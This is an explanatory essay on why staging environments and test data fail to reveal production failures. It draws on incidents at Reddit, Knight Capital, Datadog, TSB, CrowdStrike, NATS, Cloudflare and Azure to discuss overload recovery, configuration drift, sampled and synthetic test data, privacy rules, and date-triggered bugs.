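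Tests in staging probably won't reveal that the service can fail to recover from an overload. Staging receives so little artificial traffic that the service stays below 250 requests a second, where it recovers from any brief overload by itself. A load test at 800 requests a second would also pass if the service started out healthy. To expose the problem, testers would have to overload the service, bring the traffic back to normal and then wait to see whether it recovers.

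Metastable failures are common enough to matter. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang et al., 2022) identifies 22 of them at 11 organisations from public incident reports, and attributes at least four of fifteen major AWS outages over a decade to them.

Madory places the Microsoft outage in this class, and some of the evidence supports this. Exchange stayed down even after two of the conditions that triggered the outage had ended: Teams had moved to another gateway, and the American peak had passed. But the defect stayed on the servers until the repair reached them, so the outage does not show that retries alone could have kept healthy servers down. Connection attempts eased overnight but responses did not improve, which suggests that something besides retries was keeping the service from recovering. One possible cause is Microsoft's automated recovery, which the company admitted it had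 not designed for a failure this broad. When the repaired servers came back, attempts jumped again as waiting clients reconnected, and this time service returned. Retries therefore probably prolonged the outage by causing attempts to restart the still-defective servers to fail. Systems can fail to restart for several other reasons, such as having parts that each need the other to be running first.

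### Measuring growth on a small system

OpenAI's staging test checked whether the telemetry service worked. On the same kind of hardware, engineers could also have measured how the load on the API servers changed as they added nodes. In the invented example, they would measure 2,500 records a minute with 50 nodes and 10,000 with 100. Doubling the nodes quadruples the load, which suggests that the load grows with the square of the number of nodes. From these two simple measurements, they could then calculate the limit of 1,000 nodes, which a passing test on 500 nodes would not reveal.

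The measurement has to isolate the new load. If the API servers were already looking up 50,000 records a minute for other purposes, doubling the cluster would raise the total from 52,500 to 60,000. That 14% increase looks harmless, even though the new service's load has quadrupled. Engineers would need to count the new service's requests separately or measure at more cluster sizes. They would also have to think of measuring the API servers. Before the release, OpenAI's engineers carefully measured processor and memory use, but not the load on the API servers.

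The Kinesis limit was, in principle, even easier to find on a small fleet. Each server runs one thread for every other server, so it runs nine in a fleet of ten and nineteen in a fleet of twenty. Anyone who knew the operating system's thread limit could calculate the largest possible fleet without running a test. It was harder to know that the fleet would reach this limit first, out of the hundreds in an operating system. The fleet also grew long after the program was written, so somebody would have had to repeat the check each time it grew. The alarms that Amazon added on thread use do this continuously in production.

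Adding more small servers would not have revealed a fault like Microsoft's, and even measurements on different numbers of cores could mislead. In the example above, a 4-core machine handles 400 requests a second and an 8-core machine handles 800, so an engineer who looked only at requests per second would expect 6,400 from 64 cores. Measuring how busy the lock is would give a better forecast, because it is busy 20% of the time with 4 cores and 40% with 8, so it will be busy all the time with 20. But an engineer who did not suspect a lock would have no reason to measure this. It would have been simpler to test on one server of the kind used in production and raise the traffic past the expected peak until something broke.

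Growth measurements are least useful for predicting metastable failures, because the system behaves normally at every size until something overloads it. A small test can still show whether a service recovers after an overload, provided the test clients retry as real ones do and the traffic is proportional to the test system's capacity. Huang and colleagues reproduced several kinds of metastable failure in small applications of their own. But a test on a few servers cannot show how many clients will be waiting after an outage of several hours, or whether the barriers between regions will contain a failure.

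## How do settings in staging and production drift apart?

Two servers with identical hardware can run the same program differently if their settings differ. Engineers call it configuration drift when settings or versions gradually diverge between machines meant to be alike. But some settings have to differ between staging and production.

The online shop's staging environment needs its own database, with its own address and password, so that test orders don't end up among real ones. It also has to use the payment company's practice service, which doesn't charge anyone. Its limit on database connections is probably lower because its machines are smaller. Tests in staging never use the production values of these settings, so if someone mistypes the production database password, every test still passes and the shop can't take orders after the release.

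Settings or data intended for only one environment can also end up in the other. In October 2011, the American trading firm Knight Capital used test data in a weekend disaster recovery exercise. On Monday morning, one of its trading desks was still generating price quotes from the test data, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million, according to the US Securities and Exchange Commission's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013).

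Settings often drift apart unintentionally when someone fixes a problem in production. Suppose an engineer at the shop raises production's limit on database connections by hand during a sale and forgets to record the change. Staging keeps the old limit. A year later, a colleague rebuilds the production server from the written instructions, which restores the old limit just before the next sale.

### A setting that nobody had recorded

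Reddit's engineers tested each new version of Kubernetes on dedicated test clusters. They then upgraded the production clusters, starting with the least critical. On 14 March 2023 one of these upgrades stopped the whole site at once, and The Pragmatic Engineer puts the outage at 314 minutes.

Geek Cookbook's *How a Kubernetes 1.24 upgrade broke Reddit for > 5h* (2023) quotes Reddit's postmortem. The cluster used route reflectors, a few machines that tell all the others how to reach programs elsewhere in the cluster. Only Reddit's largest and oldest clusters still used them. A predecessor of the current team had set them up years earlier, and everyone who knew about them had moved to other jobs. Their configuration selected machines by a label that contained "master". Kubernetes had switched to "control-plane" in version 1.20, and version 1.24 removed the old label even from running clusters.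 After the upgrade, the configuration matched no machines, and the cluster's network failed.

The upgrade removed something the setting depended on, although nobody had changed the setting itself. The test clusters presumably had no route reflectors, so the removal would not have affected them. The configuration was "committed nowhere", so engineers had no file where they could find it. One of them happened to remember the feature and worked out its role only while the team was preparing the postmortem.

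The recovery instructions had also drifted. Kubernetes has no supported way to return to an earlier version, so the team had to restore the cluster from a backup. Reddit had tested its restore procedure many times on pilot clusters, but had written it for a version of Kubernetes that was no longer supported and for container software the company had since replaced. Some commands no longer worked, so the engineers had to rewrite the procedure while the site was down.

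### One server in eight

A single release can also make previously identical machines differ. In July 2012 Knight Capital prepared new code for its order router, a program that splits customers' orders into smaller ones and sends them to stock exchanges. Starting on 27 July, staff installed the code in stages over several days, but a technician missed one of the eight servers. No second person checked the installation, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

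The eighth server still contained a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the flag that had once turned Power Peg on. On 1 August, orders for the New York Stock Exchange's new trading programme arrived with the flag set. Seven servers handled them correctly, but the eighth ran Power Peg. It should have stopped after buying or selling enough shares to fill a customer's order. But in 2005 Knight had moved the part that counted the shares without retesting the rest, so the server kept sending orders. In about 45 minutes it turned 212 customer orders into 4 million trades, and Knight eventually lost more than $460 million.

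Installing the code in stages gave no protection, because the orders that would activate the fault only began on 1 August. A test on any of the seven updated servers would have passed. Between 8:01 that morning and the market opening at 9:30, an internal system sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error "Power Peg disabled". These emails could have warned staff, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them.

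The attempted rollback made things worse. Engineers removed the new code from the seven servers where it had been deployed correctly, which left the old code on all eight while flagged orders kept arriving. The old code had been harmless before the release only because no orders carried the flag.

### Two versions at once

Knight mixed two versions by mistake, but an ordinary gradual update does so on purpose, as in the gift notes example. At the online shop, an order passes through three programs, which handle checkout, store orders and print packing slips. If a release changes all three, an order may reach the old or new version of each, which makes eight combinations. The shop has already used the all-old combination in production, and staging tests the all-new one. The other six may last for days in production. In staging they last only for the few minutes it takes to update a handful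 of servers, and testers wait for the update to finish before they begin.

The new version must also read data that the old one wrote. A staging environment built from scratch with the new version has no such data. The researcher Tudor Dumitraș lists loss of access to stored data among four common kinds of upgrade fault. The others are simple mistakes in settings or procedure, misunderstandings of what a setting does, and broken dependencies on the surrounding system, such as when two programs need the same network port.

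These faults are common enough that *Understanding and Detecting Software Upgrade Failures in Distributed Systems* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2021) could study 123 real ones. The paper considers any failure during an upgrade catastrophic, because it prolongs the disruption that the upgrade already causes, and notes that companies now upgrade more often because many release software continuously. *UpFuzz* (Han, P C and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a tool that searches for one kind of upgrade fault, in which two versions of a storage system cannot handle each other's data formats. Of the bugs found with the tool, six crashed the whole cluster and four lost or corrupted data.

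Testing an upgrade properly therefore means running tests while it is only partly done. The shop could update one of two staging servers and run its full set of tests on both servers together, with a database that the old version has filled. It would then have to test the rollback the same way.

### An update outside the rollout

The monitoring company Datadog rolled out system updates more cautiously than most. It tried each update on experimental clusters, then on one staging cluster, then on a few, then on all of them. It then updated production one zone at a time, starting with its smallest region, and waited between a week and a month after each step. *2023-03-08 incident* (Bernaille, 2023) explains how an update still reached machines in several regions, at several cloud providers, within the same hour.

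Datadog had used this process to introduce Ubuntu 22.04, a version of the Linux operating system. It began testing in June 2022 and started the production rollout in November, and by March 2023 more than 90% of its machines ran the new version. Unlike its predecessor, the networking service in Ubuntu 22.04 deleted any unfamiliar routing rules every time it started. Routing rules determine where a machine sends network traffic. On Datadog's machines the service normally started only once, when the machine was new and had no special rules to lose, so the change did no harm in staging or in months of production.

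On 7 March 2023, Ubuntu published a security patch that restarts a machine's networking service when it is installed. Ubuntu installs security patches automatically by default. Datadog had never turned this off, although it didn't rely on it because it regularly replaced its machines with freshly patched ones. Between 06:00 and 07:00 UTC on 8 March, its machines installed the patch and restarted the service. The service then deleted networking rules that other software had added after the machines were set up, including the one that let a machine recognise traffic addressed to itself. More than 60% of Datadog's machines lost their network connection.

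In this outage, staging and production probably had the same setting, but staging still could not fail early enough to give a warning because all of Datadog's machines installed updates during the same hour of the day. Updates arrived by two routes, and the engineers' long rollout controlled only one of them. Datadog later called the other an "unsupervised global update".

A test of the patch on a new machine would have passed, because the fault appeared only on machines that had been in use for a while. The cloud providers also handled the disconnected machines differently. Amazon's cloud treated them as broken and replaced them, which brought many services back quickly but destroyed the data on the machines' own disks. Google's and Microsoft's clouds left them running, so Datadog could recover both the machines and their data with a restart. At first, Datadog's engineers thought the Amazon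 regions were in better condition. Rehearsing recovery at one provider would have taught them little about recovery at another.

### Two data centres meant to be identical

In April 2018 the British bank TSB moved its roughly 5.2 million customers from a system owned by Lloyds Banking Group to a new one. The new system ran in two data centres that shared the work, and each was supposed to handle all of it if the other failed.

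TSB's contract with its supplier SABIS included plans for a separate environment for load tests and similar checks, but TSB did not get one before the move. It ran most of these tests in production, which already served its cash machines, public website and mortgages. A review that TSB later commissioned from the law firm Slaughter and May concluded that the need to protect live services "constrained the kinds of testing that could be done" (quoted in Tech Monitor).

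The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2022), which fined TSB £18.9 million for wider failures in the project, describes the most important of these constraints. TSB planned to run the load tests across both data centres, and its testing committee confirmed this on 28 February 2018. SABIS then proposed using only one, because testing both would put cash machines out of service for three or four hours. TSB agreed because it believed the two centres were identical, so if one could carry the load, two would manage it easily.

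That reasoning was sound for capacity but did not account for how the centres would work together. A load balancer had to send all of a customer's requests to the same centre. After the move, a customer could log in at one centre and have the next request arrive at the other, which had no record of the login, so the customer saw a message that the session had expired. Both the load balancer and the login software had the wrong settings. A load test in one centre could not expose this, because every request went to that centre. Problems with online banking drove customers to branches and telephone lines, which could not handle the demand, and TSB had no practical way to return to the Lloyds system.

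The people who approved the move could not easily have spotted the gap. The testers wrote in their final report that they had used one data centre, but presented this as good news because performance with two should be better. The two-page summary that department heads relied on did not mention the risk either. The testers had agreed to the change informally and kept no record of it.

TSB (2019) disagreed with parts of Slaughter and May's review. TSB's board blamed much of the disruption on the data centres, which it found were "configured inconsistently despite having been specified to be identical". The regulator put more weight on the missing test. Comparing the two centres could have revealed inconsistent settings, but it might have missed a faulty rule for dividing customers between them if both centres had the same rule. Finding that mistake would require a test with both centres running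 or a check against the original design.

### Comparing what is declared with what is running

The usual defence against drift is to keep settings in files and save every past version. To change a setting, an engineer edits the file, a colleague reviews the edit, and software applies it to the servers. The engineer Noah Kantrowitz recommends this practice, known as GitOps, to everyone who uses Kubernetes. In its simplest form, an automatic job applies the files. Dedicated programs such as Argo CD also keep comparing the files with what the cluster actually contains, so they would detect the shop's midnight change to its connection limit within minutes. They can report a difference or reverse it.

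The shop could keep one file of settings common to staging and production, and a short file for each environment with only the values that must differ. Someone approving a change could then read the short files and check whether the change depends on anything in them.

Comparing the software on Knight's eight servers would have revealed the one that was missed. The SEC concluded that even a simple double-check by a person could have found it. TSB considered checking its suppliers' configuration line by line, but decided that this would be too expensive and unlikely to find an error. That may well be true when a person has to read thousands of lines. Software can compare two data centres far more cheaply, but someone must first specify which differences are intentional, such as the machines' addresses.

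### Testing with production's settings

A comparison can show that a setting has the intended value, but not that the program works with it. *Configuration Testing* (2019) proposes running the program's tests with the values engineers are about to release. Ordinary tests use default values or values the test's author chose, so they may never exercise the combination that production uses.

*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) describes a way to run existing tests with production's settings. When a program reads a setting during a test, the researchers' software intercepts the read and supplies production's value. Some tests are written for a particular value and would fail with other valid ones. The researchers therefore leave out any setting that the test itself assigns. They then try different values for the remaining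 settings and drop any setting for which a valid value makes the test fail. This produced 7,974 usable tests from the existing test suites of five systems. When an engineer changes a setting, only the tests that use it have to run.

These tests detected 62 of 64 real failures caused by configuration changes. The researchers built the tests from the software versions in which users had reported the failures, so developers could have caught these faults at the time. The tests also found ten wrong settings in 92 publicly available configuration files. Converting the tests exposed 14 previously unknown bugs in the programs themselves, 12 of which the developers confirmed.

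In one of the failures, somebody had turned on an authorisation setting in Hadoop, a system for processing large amounts of data. "True" was a valid value, so a check of the file alone would have accepted it. But the setting made the program run code with an old bug, which appeared only when an operator later performed a routine operation. Raising the length limit on gift notes exposed the same kind of bug in the shop's packing-slip program. A test run with the new value would catch that bug if it read the limit and printed a note of that length, but not if it always printed a short note such as "Happy birthday".

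The 62 detections are therefore impressive but depend on good existing tests. The five systems were mature projects with large test suites, and a small company's own programs may have few tests to convert. Testing with production's values can also be dangerous. If the shop ran its tests with the real database address and password, it would create test orders in the real database. So it would have to leave out the settings that must differ between staging and production.

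More recent work has focused on making the method practical. *Ctest4J* (Wang, Lian and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for Java programs that lets developers specify which settings each test uses.

### Settings nobody knew to declare

All these methods start with a list of settings, and two of the outages came from settings that were unlikely to be on such a list. Reddit's route reflectors were not in any file, so comparing files with clusters could not have checked them, and nobody could have supplied their settings to a test. Datadog's automatic updates were an operating system default, and engineers seldom write down defaults because they didn't choose them.

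Some tools can list everything in a cluster that doesn't appear in any file. On an old cluster that list may be long, and someone still has to recognise which items matter. At Reddit, nearly everyone who could have recognised the route reflectors had left.

Engineers can find out more by building a new cluster from the files alone and checking what is missing. If Reddit had done this for its oldest cluster, the copy would have had no route reflectors, and the engineers might have noticed before the original failed. But a small copy might have run well enough without them, since Reddit used them only on its largest and oldest clusters. Rebuilding would not have helped Datadog, because the networking service could restart safely on newly built machines.

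## Why does test data miss the records that break production?

Engineers choose a system's settings, even if they later forget some of them, but most of its data comes from customers, suppliers and other programs. These sources add records to production every day, and a program can run correctly for years before one of those records makes it fail.

### Where test data comes from

Developers write some test records by hand. For the online shop's gift notes, these might be "Happy birthday", an empty note and a note of exactly 200 characters. Others come from production. A sample is a selection of real records, while a masked copy has all or most of them, but software has replaced names, addresses and other identifying details. Synthetic records describe invented people and orders. Software produces them from rules, such as "one to five items per order", or with a model trained on existing records.

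| Test data | Rare values | Links between tables | Malformed old records | Volume |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written | Only those the author thinks of | Few, usually correct | Seldom present | Tiny |
| Random sample | Mostly lost | Often broken | Mostly lost | Reduced |
| Masked copy | Kept, except in masked fields | Kept if replacements are consistent | Kept, except in masked fields | Full |
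| Synthetic, from rules | Only those in the rules | As good as the rules | Only if the rules produce them | Any |
| Synthetic, from a model | Often lost or distorted | Hard to learn | Often lost | Any |

Sampling each table separately breaks the links between them. If the shop picks 1% of its customers at random and then 1% of its orders, only about one sampled order in a hundred will belong to a sampled customer. Picking the customers first and then copying all their orders avoids this. Accidental duplicates are harder to preserve. If two products share a code by mistake, a 1% random sample of products will contain both only once in 10,000 attempts.

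Masking a copy of production data can remove the values that cause trouble. Suppose a shop's now-retired program once saved a customer's entire address in the name field. Masking replaces that entry with "Customer 48172", which fits on a packing slip, so tests on the masked copy won't reveal that the original entry is too long.

Data generated by rules tends to be too regular. *The Era by Eon Benchmark* (2026), which generates the records of an imaginary company to test AI agents, lists some common signs. Customers have names like Dunn, Dunn2 and Dunn3, timestamps advance in identical steps, and every parent record has the same number of children. If every synthetic customer of the shop has three orders, no test will show how the account page handles a customer with none or 4,000.

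### One record in a million

Suppose the shop's order table has 100 million rows, and in 100 of them the delivery date is earlier than the order date. A tester copies a random sample of 100,000 rows. Each sampled row has a 0.999999 chance of being ordinary, so the chance that all of them are ordinary is 0.999999 to the power of 100,000, or about 0.90. The test system will therefore probably contain no impossible dates.

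To cut the chance of missing them to 5%, the tester needs ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999999 rows, or about 3 million. If the table had fifty kinds of oddity, each as rare as this one and unrelated to the others, a sample of 100,000 rows would contain about five of them. Even a sample of 3 million would miss at least one kind 92% of the time.

A sample of 100,000 rows is large enough to estimate an average. If 20% of all orders have a gift note, the sample will usually give a figure between 19.75% and 20.25%. A hundred strange rows among 100 million barely affect an average, so the sample can leave them out. But a program handles rows one at a time, and a single row can stop it. If the shop's accounting program reads a million old orders each night, about one of them will have an impossible date.

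### Why not copy everything?

A full copy of production would contain all 100 of those rows. Sanson (2017), in *Breach Case 4*, published by New Zealand's privacy regulator, concedes that testers are tempted to use real data because it is readily available in the variety and volume they need. But the British retailer Kiddicare had recently exposed the personal information of 794,000 people on a test version of its website.

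France's data protection authority, CNIL, advises developers not to use real production data during development and testing. Its *Sheet n°11* (2020) gives two reasons. Testing uses personal data for a purpose other than the one people supplied it for, and copying the data puts it in more places, where people who don't need it can see it. The shop's customers gave their addresses to receive parcels, and they would probably object if a contractor fixing the checkout page could browse those addresses.

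Norway's data protection authority fined the Norwegian Confederation of Sport €125,000 after a test left data on 3.2 million people, including 486,447 children, online for 87 days. According to EDPB's *Norwegian DPA* (2021), the confederation was testing how to move a database to the cloud and had not adequately assessed the risks. The authority found that synthetic data, or at least far fewer real records, would have been enough, and recommended fictitious "Donald Duck data". But fictitious data may lack the malformed old records that can make a migration fail.

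European law allows some test copies of customer data. In April 2018 the Hungarian internet provider Digi copied about a third of its customer data into a test database after a technical problem, and in September 2019 an ethical hacker accessed it, according to Lexxion. Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling in CJEU Case C-77/21 on GDPR purpose and storage limitation regulation* reports that the EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2022 that making such a copy to test and correct errors can be compatible with the original purpose of collecting the data, but that a company may not keep the copy once that work is finished. Digi had kept its copy for almost a year and a half, and Bird & Bird's *GDPR principles on purpose and storage limitation in action* reports that the Hungarian regulator fined it 100 million forints.

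In Britain, the ICO's *Processing data in the sandbox* allows either real or dummy data if the use is lawful, but the Ministry of Justice warns its staff that simply testing with live data would very probably break the law.

Masking reduces the risk but doesn't remove it, because someone who knows a person's age, gender and postcode may still be able to find that person in a masked copy. In *Synthetic Test Data Generation Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, Behjati, Arisholm and colleagues (2024) weighed this among other drawbacks when they helped to design a test environment for Norway's population registry. They could not legally use production data, and the available anonymised data did not protect people well enough to share with outside organisations, so they set out to generate records for an invented population.

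### An invented population

The registry records births, marriages, deaths and other events, and supplies them to tax, welfare and other agencies. These agencies needed to test with the same invented people. For example, to calculate someone's tax, the tax system requests data from the welfare system, and the test fails if the welfare system has no record of that person. *The challenge of generating and evolving real-life like synthetic test data* (Tammisto, Shah and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in Estonia. Agencies there create test data separately, so records from two agencies often do not match, and some describe situations that could not occur.

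Behjati and colleagues trained a neural network on 60% of 141,570 event records, each 300 characters long, and used it to generate 20,844 new ones. The mix of event types was very close to the original, differing by 0.002 on a scale from 0 (identical) to about 0.69 (completely different). But two common types made up almost 95% of the original records and dominated the comparison. Without them, the difference was about fourteen times as large, though still small. Some rare types had disappeared, and a few of the generated records had types that did not exist in the original data. The researchers concluded that the network could not separate very unlikely events from impossible ones, a distinction that matters a great deal in testing.

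The network also failed to learn exact rules. Norwegian identity numbers end in two check digits, which are calculated from the other digits. Of 20,772 different numbers the network produced, only 169 were valid, and nearly all the rest had a plausible birth date but the wrong check digits. A program that checks identity numbers would reject these records, so the code that runs after that check would go untested. Ordinary software can calculate the digits correctly, and the team already used a large amount of ordinary code to complete and check its records.

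The training records came from years of manual and automated tests, so they differed greatly from the real registry. The team published its first paper in 2019. Tammisto and colleagues report that by 2023 it had switched to another kind of model and was retraining it every quarter on 100 days of production data. This should make the invented population more realistic, but it again requires access to real records. An event that happens once in several years will probably be missing from those 100 days.

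Making test data resemble production and making it find faults are separate goals, and researchers have measured resemblance far more often. Tammisto and colleagues searched 1,013 publications and found 37 methods of making test data without real private records. None met all their needs, which included data that changes over time as real people's lives do. For instance, a test person with a newborn soon becomes useless for testing a benefit for parents of newborns.

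Synthetic data can find faults in a finished product. *SenWorld* (2026) simulated people's lives to generate 717 questions for a production smartphone assistant, and eight of them exposed failures. The assistant failed on 4% of questions that identified someone by relationship, such as "my wife", but on none of the 223 questions that asked about an event's topic or had a time limit. The study did not compare these results with results from real users' questions, so the number of faults that the synthetic questions missed is unknown.

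*DataTrace* (2026), which tests how well AI models trace faults in data pipelines, gives a reason to expect test data to miss some problems. It compares faults that researchers planted with ones that arose naturally. The natural faults were almost all logic mistakes that produced wrong results without an error message. The planted faults came from entirely different categories, and some produced error messages. The best model found the cause of 43% of the planted faults and 70% of the natural ones. These figures are rough because there were only ten natural incidents, but the score on planted faults was evidently a poor predictor of the score on natural ones.

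### CrowdStrike, 19 July 2024

In three well-documented outages, even a complete copy of production's data would probably not have helped, because the data that caused them was new.

CrowdStrike sells security software for Windows computers. It frequently sends customers files of rules for recognising attacks, and a program on each computer, called the sensor, compares the computer's activity with the rules. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) describes a new kind of rule, introduced in February 2024, that was defined with 21 fields. The sensor supplied only 20 values to compare with them.

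A wildcard in a rule's field matches any value, so the sensor does not need to read that value. CrowdStrike ran 12 automated test cases with hand-picked data, all of which had a wildcard in the 21st field. The first rules it sent to customers also had a wildcard there, so the missing 21st value did no harm for five months.

On 19 July, CrowdStrike sent out a rule with a specific value to match in the 21st field. The sensor's list had no 21st value, so the sensor read past the end of the list and crashed. Because the sensor ran in the core of Windows, the whole computer crashed with it. A validation program had approved the file because it checked the rules against a definition that wrongly specified 21 values. By 29 July, about 99% of the sensors were back online.

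Copying every earlier rule from production into the tests would have added more wildcards. The missing test, which tries a specific value in each field, takes only 21 cases. CrowdStrike now requires such tests for every kind of rule.

### UK air traffic control, 28 August 2023

NATS, which controls most air traffic over the UK, uses a program to extract the British part of each flight plan. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) reconstructs how this program failed.

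An airline had filed a valid plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris. Eurocontrol, which distributes flight plans in Europe, added waypoints, the named places that mark a route. NATS's program then looked for the waypoint where the flight would leave UK airspace, and accepted only waypoints that were also in the airline's original plan. It rejected the first two candidates because they were not in that plan. The third was DVL, the code for Deauville in France. The original plan also contained DVL, but as the code for Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program therefore placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

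The program shut itself down, as designed, to avoid sending wrong data to controllers. The backup ran the same software on the same plan and shut down too, about 20 seconds after the plan arrived. Staff could enter only about 60 plans an hour by hand, compared with the usual 800 in a busy period. The failure affected more than 700,000 people and probably cost between £75 million and £100 million.

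NATS had tested the program with large volumes of historic and simulated flight plans. According to NATS, six conditions had to coincide to cause the failure, and the system had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018 without trouble. If each condition held independently for one plan in ten, all six would coincide in one plan in a million, so the real combination must have been rarer. NATS concluded that the combination was extremely difficult to predict and that its testing had been reasonable.

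The panel, however, expected both NATS and its supplier, Frequentis Comsoft, to have tested for duplicate waypoint names. More than 3,000 waypoints around the world share a name with another, as the industry well knows. NATS's design document covered the case, but Frequentis Comsoft missed that part when it wrote the code. The panel's argument is stronger, because a tester who reads that the program must handle duplicate names can write a flight plan that contains one, however rare they are in real flights. But NATS had not turned each step in the document into a formal requirement, so someone testing only the formal requirements could have overlooked the case.

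The 15 million plans are also weaker evidence than they appear. In June 2024 NATS discovered that the 2018 version of the program had a separate check that would have sent the faulty result to staff and carried on with the next plan. Frequentis Comsoft left this check out when it rewrote much of the software in 2021, so only the plans since then had gone through the version that failed. An earlier plan of the same kind could have gone to staff without anyone noticing its significance.

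### Cloudflare, 18 November 2025

The file that disrupted Cloudflare's network listed "features", the traits that a model uses to judge whether a request comes from a person or a bot. Software rebuilt this list every few minutes by querying a database for the columns of one table. Cloudflare (2025) explains that engineers changed the database's permissions that morning so that users could see details of underlying tables they could already use. The query had never specified a database name, so it now also returned duplicate columns from the underlying tables.

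Cloudflare's traffic-handling program reserved memory for 200 features and normally used about 60. The new file had more than 200, and the program crashed. An older version, which some customers still used, kept running but gave every request a score of zero, as if it certainly came from a bot. Customers who had chosen to block bots also blocked real visitors.

The number of features must have more than tripled, from 60 to over 200, although Cloudflare describes the file as having doubled in size. A test that duplicated every feature once would have passed, because 120 features is still under the limit of 200. A file with 201 features would have tested the limit without anyone having to foresee a change in database permissions.

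### Testing with data that production has not produced yet

Boundary values are values at and just beyond a limit, such as 0, 200 and 201 characters for gift notes. Testing them takes little effort, but somebody has to know that the limit exists.

Fuzzing needs less foresight. It feeds a program large amounts of random or malformed data and checks for crashes, but engineers still have to choose which part of the program to fuzz. CrowdStrike used fuzzing before its outage but didn't finish fuzzing the kind of rule that had failed until afterwards.

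Random data would probably not have exposed the fault at NATS, because the program would have rejected it as invalid before looking for an exit point. Property-based testing suits this case better. An engineer describes what valid inputs look like and states a property that must always hold, such as "the exit comes after the entry". Software then generates thousands of valid inputs and checks whether any of them breaks the property.

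The result depends on how the software generates its inputs. A plan with 40 waypoints contains 780 pairs of waypoints. If the software made up five-letter names at random, only about one plan in 15,000 would contain a duplicate. If it picked names from a list of 100, nearly every plan would. The other five conditions would still have to occur in the same plan. If each held for one generated plan in ten, all five would occur together in about one plan in 100,000. A computer checking 100 plans a second would check that many in 17 minutes.

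Engineers can find oddities already in production by searching the whole table instead of sampling it. The shop could query its database for the longest name, the earliest date and any duplicate product codes, then invent test records with the same oddities. This takes only a few queries and keeps customers' details out of the test system, but it finds only the oddities that someone searches for.

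A team can test without such a list by replaying recorded production inputs through the new version and comparing the results with the old version's. The replay preserves real combinations of values in their real order. The shop would have to prevent the replay from charging cards or sending emails, limit who can see the data, and delete it afterwards. The same precautions apply when a company gives an AI agent a copied database to work on.

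Norway allows something similar for patient records. Developers may test with identifiable data if using fictitious or anonymous data would make their purpose disproportionately difficult to achieve, according to Direktoratet for e-helse's *Bruk av direkte identifiserbare helseopplysninger til utvikling og testing av behandlingsrettede helseregistre*. Helsedirektoratet restricts this to closed test environments. Replay is probably the best way to find faults that old records can trigger, but it could not have exposed CrowdStrike's fault, because no rule before 19 July had used the 21st field.

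A program can also check its data in production, which protects it from records that no tester imagined. Programs usually check data from outside the company but not files the company generates. Cloudflare has promised to check the files it generates as strictly as input from users. Its program could have counted the features, rejected the new file and continued with the previous one. Google's program could likewise have rejected the policy with blank fields. Such checks would not catch a wrong value that looks normal, such as a price of £10 instead of £100.

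CrowdStrike did check its rules, but its validation program contained the same mistake as the definition. The company now also tests each new rule in the part of the sensor that will read it, so the test does not depend on a correct description of that part.

The program at NATS correctly detected an impossible route, but it then stopped processing every other flight's plan as well, which caused the disruption. The panel thought the program should have been able to set the bad plan aside. Frequentis Comsoft replied that the system must never lose a plan, because later messages update earlier ones, and NATS argued that the software could not determine whether one plan was faulty or many. Both are real difficulties, but a program can keep a rejected plan for staff to deal with, raise an alarm, and shut down only if several plans fail in quick succession.

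## Why do some failures wait for a particular date?

Besides data from customers and suppliers, the online shop's programs use the current time, which they read from the machine's clock to decide whether a discount has ended or a login is still valid. An ordinary test uses whatever time the clock shows, so running the tests a thousand times in one afternoon still tests only one date.

Even a perfect staging copy won't reveal a date-triggered failure early, because its clock normally shows the same time as production's. A slow rollout rarely helps either. If a program fails only on 29 February, a five-day rollout that starts on a random day has about a 0.3% chance of including that date.

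Some defects are triggered by heavy load rather than a date, like the one that froze Microsoft's gateway servers, but regions are busy at different times. Servers usually keep UTC, the international standard time, so a defect triggered by a date can hit all of them, including the spares, in the same second.

### A date that did not exist

Microsoft's cloud, then called Windows Azure, ran customers' programs in virtual machines, which are simulated computers that share a physical server. Inside each one, a program called the guest agent first created a certificate, which the server used to encrypt passwords and other secrets before sending them. Microsoft's *Summary of Windows Azure Service Disruption on Feb 29th 2012* explains that the certificate was supposed to last a year, so the agent calculated its last day by adding one to the year.

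| Today's date | Year plus one | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 28 February 2012 | 28 February 2013 | Valid certificate |
| 29 February 2012 | 29 February 2013 | No such date, so no certificate |
| 1 March 2012 | 1 March 2013 | Valid certificate |

Microsoft had announced Azure in October 2008, so the service had never run on a 29 February. When that date began at midnight UTC, agents in new virtual machines failed to create their certificates and shut down.

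Automatic recovery then spread the damage. A server waited 25 minutes for the agent, restarted the virtual machine and tried again. After three failures, the management software treated the server as broken and moved its virtual machines to healthy servers, where their agents failed in the same way. The spread stopped in each cluster when the number of broken servers reached a limit.

Microsoft was installing a new version of its platform in many clusters at the time. The installation started new agents, which sped up the failure, but a rollback would not have helped because the old version contained the same mistake. Engineers found the mistake after two hours and 38 minutes. To protect programs that were still running, they stopped customers everywhere from starting or changing programs, which Microsoft had never done before.

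The repair caused another outage. Seven clusters had only just begun the update, so engineers prepared an older version of one server component and tried it on a single server. The virtual machines started and seemed healthy, but nobody checked their network connection. The engineers then installed the package on every server in the seven clusters at once, and all the virtual machines lost their network connection because the package contained a networking part made for the newer version.

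Microsoft promised more tests for time-related bugs and better tools for analysing code. These tools suit this kind of mistake because they can search the code on any day of the year for a calculation that adds one to the year.

### A second that happened twice

The Earth's rotation is slightly irregular, so since 1972 timekeepers have added a leap second to UTC, written as 23:59:60, whenever UTC was about to drift too far from the time shown by that rotation. Most servers use Unix time, which counts every day as exactly 86,400 seconds and has no number for an extra one, so many clocks repeat a second instead. APNIC Labs' *A Postscript to the Leap Second* suggests that this design has two goals that sometimes conflict, because a single number can't both count every second that passes and match the calendar.

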